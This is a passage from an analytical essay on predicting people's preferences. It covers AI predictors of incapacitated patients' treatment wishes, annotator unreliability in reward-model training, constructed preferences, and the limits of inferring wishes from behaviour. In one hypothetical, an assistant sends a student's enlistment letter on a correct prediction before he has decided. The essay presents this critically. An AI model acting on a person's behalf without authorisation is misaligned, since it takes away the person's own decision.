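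Earp and colleagues reply that knowing what someone wants is useful even without knowing why. If a family knows whether a grandfather would want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, they can respect his wish without understanding it. Relatives often don't know a patient's reasons either, and patients themselves sometimes can't explain them. This is a convincing argument against holding a predictor to a higher standard than relatives. But a predictor is for cases where nobody knows the wish yet, and Earp and colleagues accept that reasons can sometimes help to identify it. When someone has to extend a patient's known views to a situation the patient never discussed, the answer may depend on the patient's reasons. Someone who refused a ventilator because it would stop them talking might accept a feeding tube, while someone who refused it because they didn't want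 machines to keep them alive might not.

A language model could offer reasons with its prediction. In an example from the 2026 reply, it might point to an email in which a patient described his friend's father, who could not communicate after a stroke, and said he would never want to live like that. Relatives could then consider how much weight to give the email.

Marchegiani argues that the predictor is unnecessary when this kind of evidence exists, because relatives and doctors would do better to read the evidence directly. Fine-tuning discards information they need, such as when the patient wrote a message, to whom, and whether it was a joke. If no relevant evidence exists, the model will still produce a plausible answer, probably from patterns it learned from other people and possibly in the patient's style. The family could then mistake a population average for the patient's own view.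 Marchegiani instead proposes a retrieval system that would search the patient's records for relevant statements, sort them into evidence for and against a treatment, and show them word for word with dates and sources. Relatives and doctors would still make the decision.

A model may present an average preference as one patient's own. This risk is real, since the digital twins that Peng and colleagues tested produced results very close to those of a model with no personal file. A retrieval system avoids this particular error because relatives can see when it finds nothing.

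But Marchegiani's dilemma leaves out a common kind of case. A patient may have written for years about their independence, their dislike of hospitals and the months they spent nursing their mother, but never mentioned tube feeding. No single passage settles the question, but together they are evidence about this particular person. Someone has to infer a wish from them, and relatives also use their general knowledge of people to do this. Whether a model would make that inference better than a family reading the same passages is an empirical question. A predictor could also cite passages found by a retrieval system, so that relatives could check whether they support its conclusion.

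Someone with a morbid fear of needles might refuse a drip even though they wanted to live and thought the treatment worthwhile. Earp and colleagues say that the predictor should follow the person's deeper values and recommend the drip, instead of predicting the refusal. That seems right here, but it makes the standard harder to apply. If a model's prediction differs from what someone has said they would choose, its developers could call this either an error or a better reading of the person's values. They would need independent evidence of those values to tell which it was.

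### People who would have changed

Jeffrey Bishop, a philosopher and physician, objects that a predictor assumes a patient's preferences will continue as they were in the past. Illness, religious experience or the love of a family can transform what matters to someone, and data from before the change will not show it. For example, a person who always said they would rather die than depend on others might come to value the time with their grandchildren once they were dependent.

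Earp and colleagues answer that relatives also rely on "static memories" of past conversations and behaviour. A model could draw on far more material than any relative remembers, and some of it could be more recent. For example, it might include messages from the patient's last weeks, when a son or daughter might not have visited for months and an advance directive might be many years old.

This reply shows that relatives may have the same problem as models, but it doesn't solve the problem for either. More recent data would help if the patient had already changed before losing capacity, so the limit is practical to that extent. It wouldn't help if the change would have come only from living through the illness. Two people with identical records might have responded differently to dependence, which neither had faced when the records ended. If they would have made up their minds only in that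 situation, the limit is constitutive, and the question of what the patient would have chosen may have no definite answer.

Wilkinson and colleagues describe a proposed "digital life model" that would account more fully for change by simulating how a person's outlook might develop in different futures. It would use evidence about how similar people expected to react to an event and how they actually reacted. It is meant mainly to help competent adults think about their own decisions. To predict how one person will change, though, it would still rely on the average change among other people, and researchers would have to decide which people count as similar.

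### Why nobody can check the prediction

Researchers can check a digital twin's survey answers by asking the person it models. Earp and colleagues explain why this isn't possible for a patient like S. There may be no record of what she thought about the decision beforehand, and she can't confirm a prediction now. If doctors stop treatment and she dies, nobody can ask her later. Even a patient who recovers can only report what they think after the illness, which may have changed them, so their approval wouldn't prove that they would have made the same choice before it. A relative's prediction is equally hard to check.

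Researchers therefore study competent people instead. They describe an imagined situation, record what each person says they would want, and compare the answers with predictions from relatives and models. This is a fair way to compare methods because each is tested against the same answers. The Swiss study used it to show that a model predicted stated wishes about resuscitation better than partners did.

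Accurately predicting people's stated wishes doesn't show that they would choose the same thing if the situation arose. The Swiss survey asked people to imagine that their heart or breathing had stopped and say whether they wished to be resuscitated. *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences* found that people who overestimated the chance of survival were more likely to want resuscitation. A model could score well by reproducing choices that some participants might have reversed if they had known the real odds. People may also give the answer they think sounds responsible, or not know what they would want until they are ill.

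Better data on what people say they would want can't remove this problem. Wilkinson and colleagues note that if people forecast their own wishes badly, researchers reason in a circle when they use those forecasts both to train a model and to test it. The model could become very good at predicting the forecasts without getting any better at predicting what people would choose.

Participants in such studies also differ from the patients for whom hospitals would use a predictor. In the study of couples, 85% described their health as good or better. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers could make predictions from older data, compare them with what the patients say shortly before losing capacity, and ask again if the patients recover. This test would be much closer to real decisions, but it would still leave out patients who lose capacity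 suddenly and never recover, as S did.

A simpler addition would be to retest the same healthy people to measure how much of the best model's 29% error rate comes from inconsistent answers. But even people who answered consistently might still choose differently in a real emergency.

### Drafts that the person can still edit

Several recent proposals avoid part of this problem by using the predictor while the person still has capacity. Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested having it draft an advance directive, which the person could then correct or approve, with their family's help if they wanted it. Earp and colleagues take up this suggestion in their 2026 reply. Others have suggested a similar AI-assisted living will.

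Having the person review and sign the model's draft changes what the text represents, as well as its accuracy. Funer and Hempeler draw on the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who argue that an advance directive is both evidence of what someone would choose and a choice in itself, made with the authority to decide about one's own body. Someone hasn't refused a treatment just because a model predicts with 99% accuracy that they would, but they have refused it if they read the prediction, think about it and sign it. The objections about statistics and reasons are then much weaker, because the person can reject a draft that treats them as typical and can add reasons of their own.

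*P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, from NUS Medicine at the National University of Singapore, describes a "patient co-pilot" that learns from a person's responses to scenarios how they weigh longevity, comfort, independence and the burden on others. It is designed to show which values led to each suggestion and where those values conflict. Without this, someone who wants to live as long as possible but also dreads being a burden might get a single confident prediction based on whichever value appeared more often in the data.

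In *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025), fifteen people aged 40 and over trained an AI agent to represent them in five imagined decisions about resuscitation. These ranged from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life, when relatives disagreed about what to do. Participants set out their preferences in each round, and they agreed with the agent on 65 of 75 decisions (86.7%), according to the project page.

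That is higher than the Swiss models' accuracy, but the agent had an easier task. People had just told it what mattered to them, and most of the scenarios gave far more detail than the Swiss question. The study was also small, and the figure doesn't show how often a simple rule such as "resuscitate only if recovery is likely" would have matched the same people's choices. The result is better evidence that an agent can apply recently stated wishes than that it could infer the wishes of someone who had never discussed them.

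The participants' ideas about how to use the agent are more informative. Some wanted it to help them work out their preferences or to teach them through simulated scenarios. Others imagined it defending their wishes in a family dispute, or acting as a proxy whose decisions a human had to approve. Six of the 15 could not name anyone they trusted to decide for them. For people in that position, the alternative to an agent may be a doctor or public guardian who has never met them.

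However, Earp and colleagues cite a review that found no evidence that advance planning influences treatment decisions at the end of life or makes care more likely to match patients' goals. Many people don't start planning, and those who do may not update their documents or may write instructions that doctors can't find. An automatic draft would make starting easier, and occasional prompts to review it could catch some of the changes that an old document misses. Funer and Hempeler accept that predictors may still be useful when nobody has managed to obtain an explicit wish.

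The draft also has to leave the person room to disagree. Someone who finds the subject frightening may sign whatever the model has written, and the model's guess would then be treated as that person's own decision. Even a careful reader might come to want what the draft suggests. In one trial, people changed their choices about resuscitation after discussing it.

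## Experiments in which asking people shapes what they want

When a discussion changes what a patient says about resuscitation, the patient may have had the same wish all along and expressed it badly at first, or may have made up their mind during the discussion. There is similar uncertainty about the comparisons that developers use to train reward models, because an annotator who picks one answer over another may have had no preference between them until asked.

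### Defending the answer they rejected

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested annotators with a method from psychology called choice blindness. In the original studies, people chose between photographs of faces, and the researchers secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one before asking people to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and many confidently gave detailed reasons for choices they hadn't made.

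Wu recruited 50 people online and gave each of them 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. Participants read a conversation, saw two responses side by side and picked the better one. After half of these choices, they saw the chosen response alone on a new page and were asked to justify their choice. For four of the 20 pairs, that page instead presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants objected to 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 never objected.

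Given two explanations of why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant picked the response that traced the name to the planet Venus. The next page swapped in the other response, which says that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised its "specific and accurate information". This can't have been the reason for the original choice. Asking annotators to explain their choices is therefore a poor check on whether those choices are real, especially since justifications for unnoticed swaps were about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write.

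The experiment provides less evidence about the original choices. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that they had not picked the response on the page. Some participants wrote justifications that fitted their original choice, and nine who had never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards. Others may have preferred one text but forgotten which one they had picked, since the texts were unfamiliar and they could no longer see both.

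Showing people the same pairs again some days later would test their choices better. In the small retest described earlier, people repeated about two thirds of their choices between AI answers. Random choices would match about half the time, so the answers people picked reflected some preference, though many of their choices were still unsettled.

A swap can also change what people want later. Wu cites studies in which swapped choices between faces carried over into later choices, and studies in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions changed how they intended to vote.

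### Why accuracy hides unreliable labels

Wu's swaps came after participants had chosen, so they did not affect the choices. To study the effect of unreliable labels, Wu ran a separate simulation, randomly flipping a share of the labels in 160,800 comparisons and training reward models on the result. The models' accuracy on clean test data barely changed at first, but the average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers shrank quickly.

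The Bradley-Terry formula shows how both can happen. Suppose people choose A over B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2. If a researcher flips one label in five, A's share of the wins becomes

0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.12 ≈ 0.73

which corresponds to a gap of 1. The gap has halved, but A is still ahead. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, so it falls only when the noise reverses the order of a pair.

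In the simulation, halving the gap took 16% wrong labels for a small reward model and 33% for a larger one. With 10% wrong, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points. Wu then used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 responses. The more labels were wrong, the less this improved the responses, and with half of them wrong it was no better than picking at random. Even then, the reward model's scores kept rising as the number of responses grew, so a developer who relied on those scores would have wrongly seen steady progress.

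When an annotator has no preference and picks at random, the label does less damage than a flipped one, because it still agrees with the majority half the time. About a third of the labels would have to be random to do as much harm as flipping 16%. The damage also depends on which pairs are mislabeled. Flipping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the smallest gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left most of it intact. People are probably also least reliable on close calls, since people in the retest repeated slight preferences less often than strong ones.

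Repeated judgements would reduce the error if annotators have preferences but report them unreliably, so in that case the limit on predicting what they want is practical. If they have no preference to predict, asking again would only show that they have none.

### Three scores for the same greeting

Survey researchers use the term non-attitudes for answers from people who have no opinion but respond anyway, perhaps to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. In a 1964 study, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people gave almost random answers when asked the same political question months apart. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, place annotation responses on a range from non-attitudes to genuine preferences. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across different wordings, fit the person's related views and predict what they do.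 Constructed preferences, which people put together on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind, fall in between and carry some information. The researchers treat measurement faults, such as an annotator misreading the task, as a separate category.

In PRISM, a dataset of people's chats with AI models, some annotators scored the same response to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" Another gave first 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points. They judged 25 to be non-attitudes and 14 to be constructed preferences.

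The researchers picked these 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the results don't show that more than half of all annotations are empty. In the wider set of near-identical pairs, scores differed by less than 15 points about 80% of the time. The researchers used the content to distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. A large swing on a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a preference about. The scores alone can't distinguish an annotator who has no view from one who is torn between two views.

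Inconsistency matters more when annotators judge harm. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100, one annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did. Removing the highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

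Because the inconsistent ratings leaned towards treating prompts as harmless, adding more of them would not cancel this bias. But the annotators who remain after filtering aren't necessarily right. Someone who gives nearly every prompt a 95 may look more consistent than someone who draws fine distinctions between similar prompts, and removing the second person would discard a point of view along with any noise. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models. They also note that consistency can't show which question people are answering. Two annotators may both look reliable even if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting.

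### A conversation that changed one answer in eight

Hospital patients have much more at stake than annotators when they say what they want. In *A Randomized Trial of Shared Decision-Making in Code Status Discussions*, Becker, Gross and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors in six Swiss teaching hospitals ask newly admitted patients about resuscitation. They randomly assigned 206 junior doctors to one of two workshops of the same length. One covered general communication skills. The other taught doctors to use a checklist and a decision aid with pictures of resuscitation and of a patient on a ventilator, and a graph of realistic outcomes. Fewer than one in five patients whose hearts stop in hospital survive to go home, and about 40% of the survivors have substantial neurological damage.

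The doctors then spoke to 2,663 patients, whose average age was 68.

| Result | Usual discussion | Structured discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Refused resuscitation | 37.2% | 50.0% |
| Refusal on record at 30 days | 36.7% | 48.0% |
| Knowledge of resuscitation (0 to 6) | 3.2 | 4.0 |
| Decisional conflict (0 to 100) | 21.8 | 14.4 |
| Felt pressure (0 to 10) | 0.4 | 0.7 |

Decisional conflict is a questionnaire measure of how unsure someone feels about a choice. The difference in refusals means that at least about one patient in eight would have answered differently if a doctor from the other group had asked. A predictor of resuscitation wishes trained only on the usual discussions would miss many of these refusals. Its developers might not notice, because they would probably test it on answers from the same kind of discussion.

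The 30-day figures come from medical records, where a refusal stays until somebody changes it, so they may not show whether the change in patients' preferences lasted. Asking patients again might have given a different result. Simon (2008) found that preferences that shifted while people were making a decision returned to their starting point within a week, and within 15 minutes in a second experiment. Those experiments involved different decisions, so patients' refusals may well be more durable, but Becker and colleagues' trial doesn't establish this. It also did not measure regret or collect detailed records of what the doctors said.

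### When the later answer is the person's own

Both experiments show that what people say they want can depend on how they are asked. But only the hospital trial gives a reason to think the later answer is more the person's own.

A better test than confidence or persistence is whether someone could learn what had changed their answer and still stand by it. People in choice blindness studies also defend swapped choices confidently, and some swaps influenced what people chose later. If Wu told the participant in the Lucifer example that they had really picked the other response, the participant would lose their main reason for defending this one. But if a doctor told a patient, "You refused after seeing the survival figures," the figures would still be true and still matter to the decision. The higher knowledge scores suggest that accurate information caused at least part of the change in patients'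 answers.

The pictures may also have frightened some patients into refusing. Reported fears were similar in the two groups, which counts against this explanation, but patients in the structured discussions felt slightly more pressure. The experiment proposed earlier, which shows people different examples and then checks whether their answers converge, would also help test this. Researchers could use accurate decision aids that begin either with how many people survive or with how many die.

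Even if information explains the whole effect, many patients may already have had a firm wish not to live with severe brain damage, but underestimated how likely it was. A model that included this wish could have combined it with the real odds and predicted their refusal before the discussion. Other patients may not have known how to weigh a small chance of recovery against the risk of severe disability until a doctor asked. The trial can't show how many patients were in each group.

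### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

The best-known evidence that people construct preferences as they answer comes from experiments with gambles. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, describes one that he and Sarah Lichtenstein ran on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. A typical pair of bets looked like this:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, for 12 chips | 1 in 12, for 24 chips |
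| Long shot | 2 in 12, for 79 chips | 10 in 12, for 5 chips |

Participants chose between a safer bet and a long shot, which both paid nine chips on average, and they picked each about equally often. Later they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of the people who had chosen the safer bet, 87% asked a higher price for the long shot, which implied the opposite preference.

Slovic explains that prices and winnings are both amounts of money, so people setting a price start from the amount they could win and don't adjust it enough for the odds. When choosing between bets, they give the odds more weight. Collecting more data would therefore make a researcher surer that these people prefer the safer bet if the data were choices, but the long shot if they were prices. Neither method obviously reveals their true preference.

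Economists tried to eliminate these reversals by raising the stakes and explaining the task more carefully, but failed. Reversals did disappear in experimental markets with repeated trades, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. That experience may have helped people discover which bet they really preferred, or it may have taught them to answer consistently.

These experiments don't show that people construct every preference. The gamblers would presumably prefer winning 79 chips to losing 5 however anyone asked them. Slovic applies the idea mainly to important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar choices, such as those about jobs, homes and surgery. He and his colleagues suggest that when people have no clear values about such a question, the person asking should help them build a defensible answer instead of looking for one they already have. Slovic also cites the philosopher Douglas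 MacLean, who argued that if patients form preferences while a doctor informs them, the doctor is helping to construct those preferences and should do so consciously, without dominating the patient.

### Putting a wish into words

The philosopher Charles Taylor argues that how people interpret their feelings is part of what those feelings are, so putting a feeling into words can change it. This gives a reason to expect that some wishes will take shape only as people express them. Suppose someone has a job offer far from their ageing parents and feels uneasy about accepting it. At first they call this unease a sense of duty, but after talking to a friend they come to see it as a fear that their siblings will blame them. The unease now feels slightly different, and they may be less inclined to stay.

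Taylor thinks some descriptions of a feeling fit better than others and that a person can be wrong about themselves, so people can't turn a feeling into anything they like by redescribing it. The conversation is therefore partly discovery. But even a perfect record of the person's unease before the conversation would show only a vague feeling that could have developed in more than one way.

### Sartre's student

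Another argument for a constitutive limit starts from what it is to make a decision. In *Decision, Intention and Certainty*, Hampshire and Hart (1958) distinguish being certain of what you will do because of evidence from being certain because you have decided. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) explains the difference through the reasons involved. A player may expect to lose a match because their opponent is better, or because they have decided to lose to save their strength. The opponent's skill is evidence about whether the player will lose, which is a question anyone could ask, while the benefit of saving strength bears on whether to lose, which only the player can settle.

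*Existentialism is a Humanism* (Sartre, 1946) describes a student who faced the second kind of question. During the German occupation of France, he asked Sartre whether to stay with his mother or leave to fight with the Free French. His brother had been killed in 1940, his father had gone off as a collaborator, and he lived alone with his mother, who depended on him. Moral principles did not settle the matter, because loving his neighbour could mean helping his mother or his country. He also couldn't decide by measuring how much he loved his mother, because Sartre thought the strength of that love would partly consist in whether he stayed. Sartre told him that he was free and had to choose.

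Suppose a survey found that 70% of students in this position stayed at home. Someone betting on what the student would do should use that figure, but it would be a poor reason for the student to stay, because he can't learn from it what his mother or the war should mean to him.

If Sartre's student had no settled wish when he came for advice, no amount of data about his past could have revealed one. But he may have known what he wanted and hoped to hear it from someone else. Sartre observes that people who choose an adviser often have a fair idea of what the advice will be.

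### What a correct prediction would lack

Someone who knew the student well might have predicted his decision before he made it. Hieronymi accepts this possibility, and argues that people can even be certain of their own decisions in advance. If a close friend tells you that you will adopt a child, you might trust the friend and believe the prediction but not yet have decided, because you don't yet see the reasons the way the friend expects you to. As the reasons become clearer, your confidence in the prediction can grow without interfering with the decision.

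Some philosophers think that you can't treat your future action as certain while you are still deciding whether to do it, at least from the same point of view. Hieronymi's example is a good reason to doubt this. It also shows that a constitutive limit need not make predictions inaccurate, because a model could correctly predict a wish that doesn't exist yet if it knew enough about how the person would form it.

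Even if the prediction were correct, the student would not yet have made the decision. Suppose an assistant correctly predicts that he will join the Free French and sends his letter of enlistment that evening. He has not weighed his mother's needs against the war or accepted responsibility for leaving her. On Hieronymi's reading, Sartre calls it bad faith when people treat a prediction about themselves as settling what they will do, because they are pretending that the decision is not theirs. Here the student wouldn't have to pretend, because the assistant would have acted before he could decide.

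Nobody could then check the prediction either, because the student never got to make the decision. Telling him the prediction first would let him decide, but it could also influence his decision. If he were evenly torn and inclined to follow any confident forecast, he would do whatever the model predicted, whether that was staying or going. A model could be right every time about people like him without having identified a preference in any of them. To measure how well it predicts their decisions, researchers would have to withhold its predictions from these people until after they had decided.

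How much it matters that a person hasn't made a decision depends on the choice. People who don't care about the table in a picture rarely want to decide which wood it is made of, and they can easily correct a bad guess. People can also delegate a whole class of choices to somebody else. Neither reason for acting on a prediction applies to the student, who cares a great deal, might not be able to reverse his enlistment, and has not asked anyone to choose for him.

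### Training people to fit the model

In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues influence people so that their answers fit a preference model, whereas researchers usually try to make the model fit people better. Their participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid. The vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching its goal.

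Suppose two paths of three moves start four moves from the goal, which is worth 50 points. On path A, the vehicle drives away from the goal and picks up the only two coins on the map, for a score of −1. On path B, it drives straight towards the goal and scores −3, but ends one move away from it. Two models use the same points to predict which path people will choose. A model based on partial return adds up the points along each path and predicts that people will choose A 88% of the time. A model based on regret measures how many points each path loses compared with the best possible driving. Path B loses none and path A loses 4, so this model predicts that people will choose B 98% of the time.

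Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried showing people the totals that a model uses, training them to follow the model, and changing the question from "Which path do you prefer?" to wording like "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" Showing the totals and training people both brought their choices significantly closer to the intended model. Changing the question usually had a smaller effect. Some people were trained on one game and then judged paths in another. Those who had learned partial return still followed it more closely than untrained people did, but training in regret made no clear difference. The training groups had only about ten people each.

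The researchers say that their method changes how people express their preferences without changing the underlying reward function. That is plausible in the game, because they had taught everyone the points beforehand. This also let them check whether a reward model trained on people's answers led to good driving. Even with this fixed target, a closer fit did not always improve the driving. People trained in partial return made choices that matched that model better, but the rewards learned from those choices produced good driving less often than the rewards learned from untrained people's choices.

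Annotators who compare an assistant's answers have no such points to learn. If they already have a settled preference, training could help them report it more clearly. If they don't, training gives them a rule for producing answers, and the reward model partly learns that rule. A reward model that fit their answers better would not show which had happened. Developers could run the same kind of test by training two similar groups of annotators in different rules, explaining both rules to everyone, and then asking which answers they would want for themselves. If the groups still disagreed in line with their training, the training would have changed the preferences it was supposed to measure.

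## A feed that learns from clicks when the user is in conflict

A system can avoid influencing people with its questions by inferring their preferences from what they do instead. Most social media feeds work largely this way, predicting which posts a user will click on, watch or reply to and ranking posts by those predictions. Preferences inferred from behavior are called revealed preferences, and those a person expresses when asked are called stated preferences.

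What a user does can conflict with what she says she wants. Suppose she opens a feed at 1 a.m. on five nights out of seven but says that she wants to sleep. She may want the feed, she may want sleep and be acting against that wish, or she may have no preference and open the feed from habit. Her behaviour would be the same in all three cases, but a feed that treats clicks as wishes responds as if she wants to be there.

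### Wishes, and how people act on them

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that behaviour alone can't decide between such accounts. They divide a person into two parts. The reward function R gives a number to every action in every situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner p turns those wishes into behaviour, and it includes all the person's skill, bias and weakness of will. The result is a policy π, a rule that gives the person's action in every situation:

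p(R) = π

An observer sees only the behaviour π and has to infer both the planner p and the reward function R. The theorem states that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore doesn't rule out any wish.

Armstrong and Mindermann construct three such pairs, which they call degenerate because each simply copies the behaviour into the reward or the planner. They correspond to the three accounts of the woman with the feed:

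| Account | Reward function | Planner |
|---|---|---|
| She wants what she does | 1 for whatever she does in each situation, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the highest immediate reward |
| She wants the opposite | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the action with the lowest immediate reward |
| She wants nothing | 0 for everything | Does what she does, whatever the reward |

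An experiment can't show whether she wants the feed or opens it from habit unless the observer assumes something about how habits work. If a researcher hid the app in a folder, someone acting from habit would probably give up and go to sleep, while someone who wanted the feed would look for it. But the planner in the last row can have any habit, including searching through folders. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further experiments add nothing. Her statement that she wants to sleep doesn't settle the matter either, because speaking is also behaviour, and it is evidence of a wish only if the observer assumes that people usually mean what they say.

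Even a complete record can't show which of two opposite wishes the user has, because both would leave the same record. Caution doesn't remove the danger. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier result which implies that, whatever an assistant does, its loss under some possible reward function is at least half the largest loss any policy could cause.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

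When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function. Suppose we have the shortest program that describes a pair producing the woman's behaviour. Running that planner on that reward function gives her behaviour, and a few more lines of code turn the behaviour into any of the pairs in the table. For example, one line could assign a reward of 1 to whatever action the program outputs. The program for each degenerate pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest one.

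Reversing signs causes a similar problem. Most people would say that she wants sleep and sometimes gives in to temptation. Putting a minus sign in front of that account's reward function and another inside its planner gives a second account that produces exactly the same behaviour. In the second account, she has the opposite wishes but plans as if they were reversed, and the description is barely longer than the original.

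Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the right account is longer than the degenerate ones. A reasonable account has to specify how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People's judgements about what is irrational also differ between cultures and can change within one person.

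These arguments show that the right account is complicated, but not that a shorter one exists. If a person's wishes and weaknesses produce their behaviour, describing them may be the shortest way to generate it. Few physicists would accept similar reasoning in their own field, where it would suggest that simplicity can't help them separate the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. But even if the right account is the shortest, the version with reversed signs is only a few symbols longer, and switching to another programming language can change the lengths by more than that, so the difference in length is very weak evidence of whether someone wants to sleep.

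### Assumptions borrowed from other people

People infer each other's wishes from behaviour every day and often agree about what someone wants. The theorem doesn't rule this out. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others tend to want and how they tend to err. They call these normative assumptions and argue that observation alone can't supply them.

If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, with only random errors, then the woman's opening the feed on five nights out of seven means that she prefers it to sleep by ln(5/2), or about 0.9. But suppose that having a phone within reach at 1 a.m. adds a pull of 2 to the feed's score, unrelated to what she wants. Her wish is then 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so she prefers sleep. Watching her for more nights would measure the 0.9 more precisely but would not reveal how much the pull contributes to it.

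An estimate of how strongly the user is tempted has to come from somewhere other than the clicks, and most of what researchers know about temptation comes from studying people in general. Population data therefore makes it possible to infer one person's wish, but it also moves the estimate of that wish closer to the average person's.

Suppose that across the population, the wish for the feed at 1 a.m. averages −1 and the pull averages 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, and that the two are unrelated. A user with the average total of 1 opens the feed on 73% of nights. Another user has a total of 3 and opens it on 95% of nights. Her total is 2 above average, and the best estimate attributes half of that to her wish and half to the pull, which puts her wish at 0, as if she didn't care either way. If she in fact loves the feed and feels only the average pull, her true wish is 1, and the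 estimate will still be wrong after ten years of data.

In the earlier example of partial pooling, the weight on someone's own answers approached 1 as they gave more answers. Here the weight on her own behaviour never rises above one half, because each night reveals only the sum of wish and pull. If someone's wishes are unusual, the system will keep estimating them as more typical than they are unless it gets another kind of evidence.

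### Learning how someone errs

Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tested whether a system could learn a person's errors from data. In their example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and finishes late. Someone who knows that people underestimate how long work takes won't conclude that the student wanted to miss the deadline. A model that allows only for random errors can't correct for this tendency.

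The researchers simulated people moving around a grid in which some squares were worth points. Some stopped at a small reward on the way to a larger one. Others foresaw the temptation and took a longer route to avoid it, and a third group misjudged the risk of slipping onto a bad square. A neural network learned how each kind of person planned, and the researchers then inferred the rewards from the behaviour. They measured success by how many of the available points an agent would earn using the inferred rewards.

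| Method | Average share of available points |
|---|---|
| Assume that people never err | 67% |
| Assume that people err only at random | 80% |
| Learn errors from tasks where the rewards are known | 90% |
| Learn errors and rewards together, starting from a nearly rational planner | 86% |
| Learn errors and rewards together from scratch | 3% |

The 3% is what we would expect from the theorem, since learning from scratch assumes nothing about how to tell wishes from errors. Learning from known rewards did best, and a system might use it to rely less on the average person. If the system saw how this woman puts off things she clearly wants to do, such as packing for a holiday, it could estimate how easily she herself is tempted. But the method assumes that people err in the same way across tasks, which Shah and colleagues acknowledge is probably false. Someone also has to decide which of her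 wishes are clear enough to count as known.

Shah and colleagues were cautious because the neural network planned imprecisely. When they replaced it with a nearly exact calculation, the agent earned 98% of the points for simulated people who never erred, compared with 86% to 87% for the learned planners. They concluded that the network's imprecision outweighed the benefit of learning. Their full results are more favourable to learning, since the agent using the nearly exact calculation earned less than 10% for two of the six kinds of people who also chose partly at random, and averaged 72% overall.

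Later work found that errors can also make wishes easier to infer. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), a rational person moves away from a dangerous hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from their choice. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. Similarly, someone who leaves their phone in the kitchen at 11 p.m. because they know they will be tempted gives better evidence of wanting sleep than someone who is never tempted and goes to bed. An observer still has to know that the person is an optimist, or expects to be tempted, to interpret the behaviour correctly.

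### Longer sessions and less satisfied users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a model of feeds with the example of a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it. The guest may have loved the crisps, or may have hoped someone would take the bowl away. In the model, a user has an impulsive self that reacts to each item and a forward-looking self that wants to stop at some point.

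Four quantities determine what happens. The average value of an item while the user is still interested is v, and W is the value of spending the same time on something else. After each item, the forward-looking self remains interested with probability q. The impulsive self demands one more item with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. If the user visits at all, the expected number of items and the expected benefit are

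items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the session that the user wants, and the second covers the scrolling after they have had enough. With v = 1.5 and W = 1, changing the content has these effects:

| Content | Items wanted | Extra items | Session length | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (q = 0.9, p = 0) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
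| Interesting for longer (q = 0.93, p = 0) | 14 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish (q = 0.9, p = 0.8) | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| More moreish still (q = 0.9, p = 0.83) | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |

A platform that measures only session length can't distinguish the two kinds of content that each lead to a 14-item session. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that if a platform can change only moreishness, the content that maximises session length gives the user no benefit. Any further increase in moreishness makes the user quit, so the platform sees engagement rise steadily and then drop to zero. This happens even though the platform in the model is trying to help its users and has no interest in profit.

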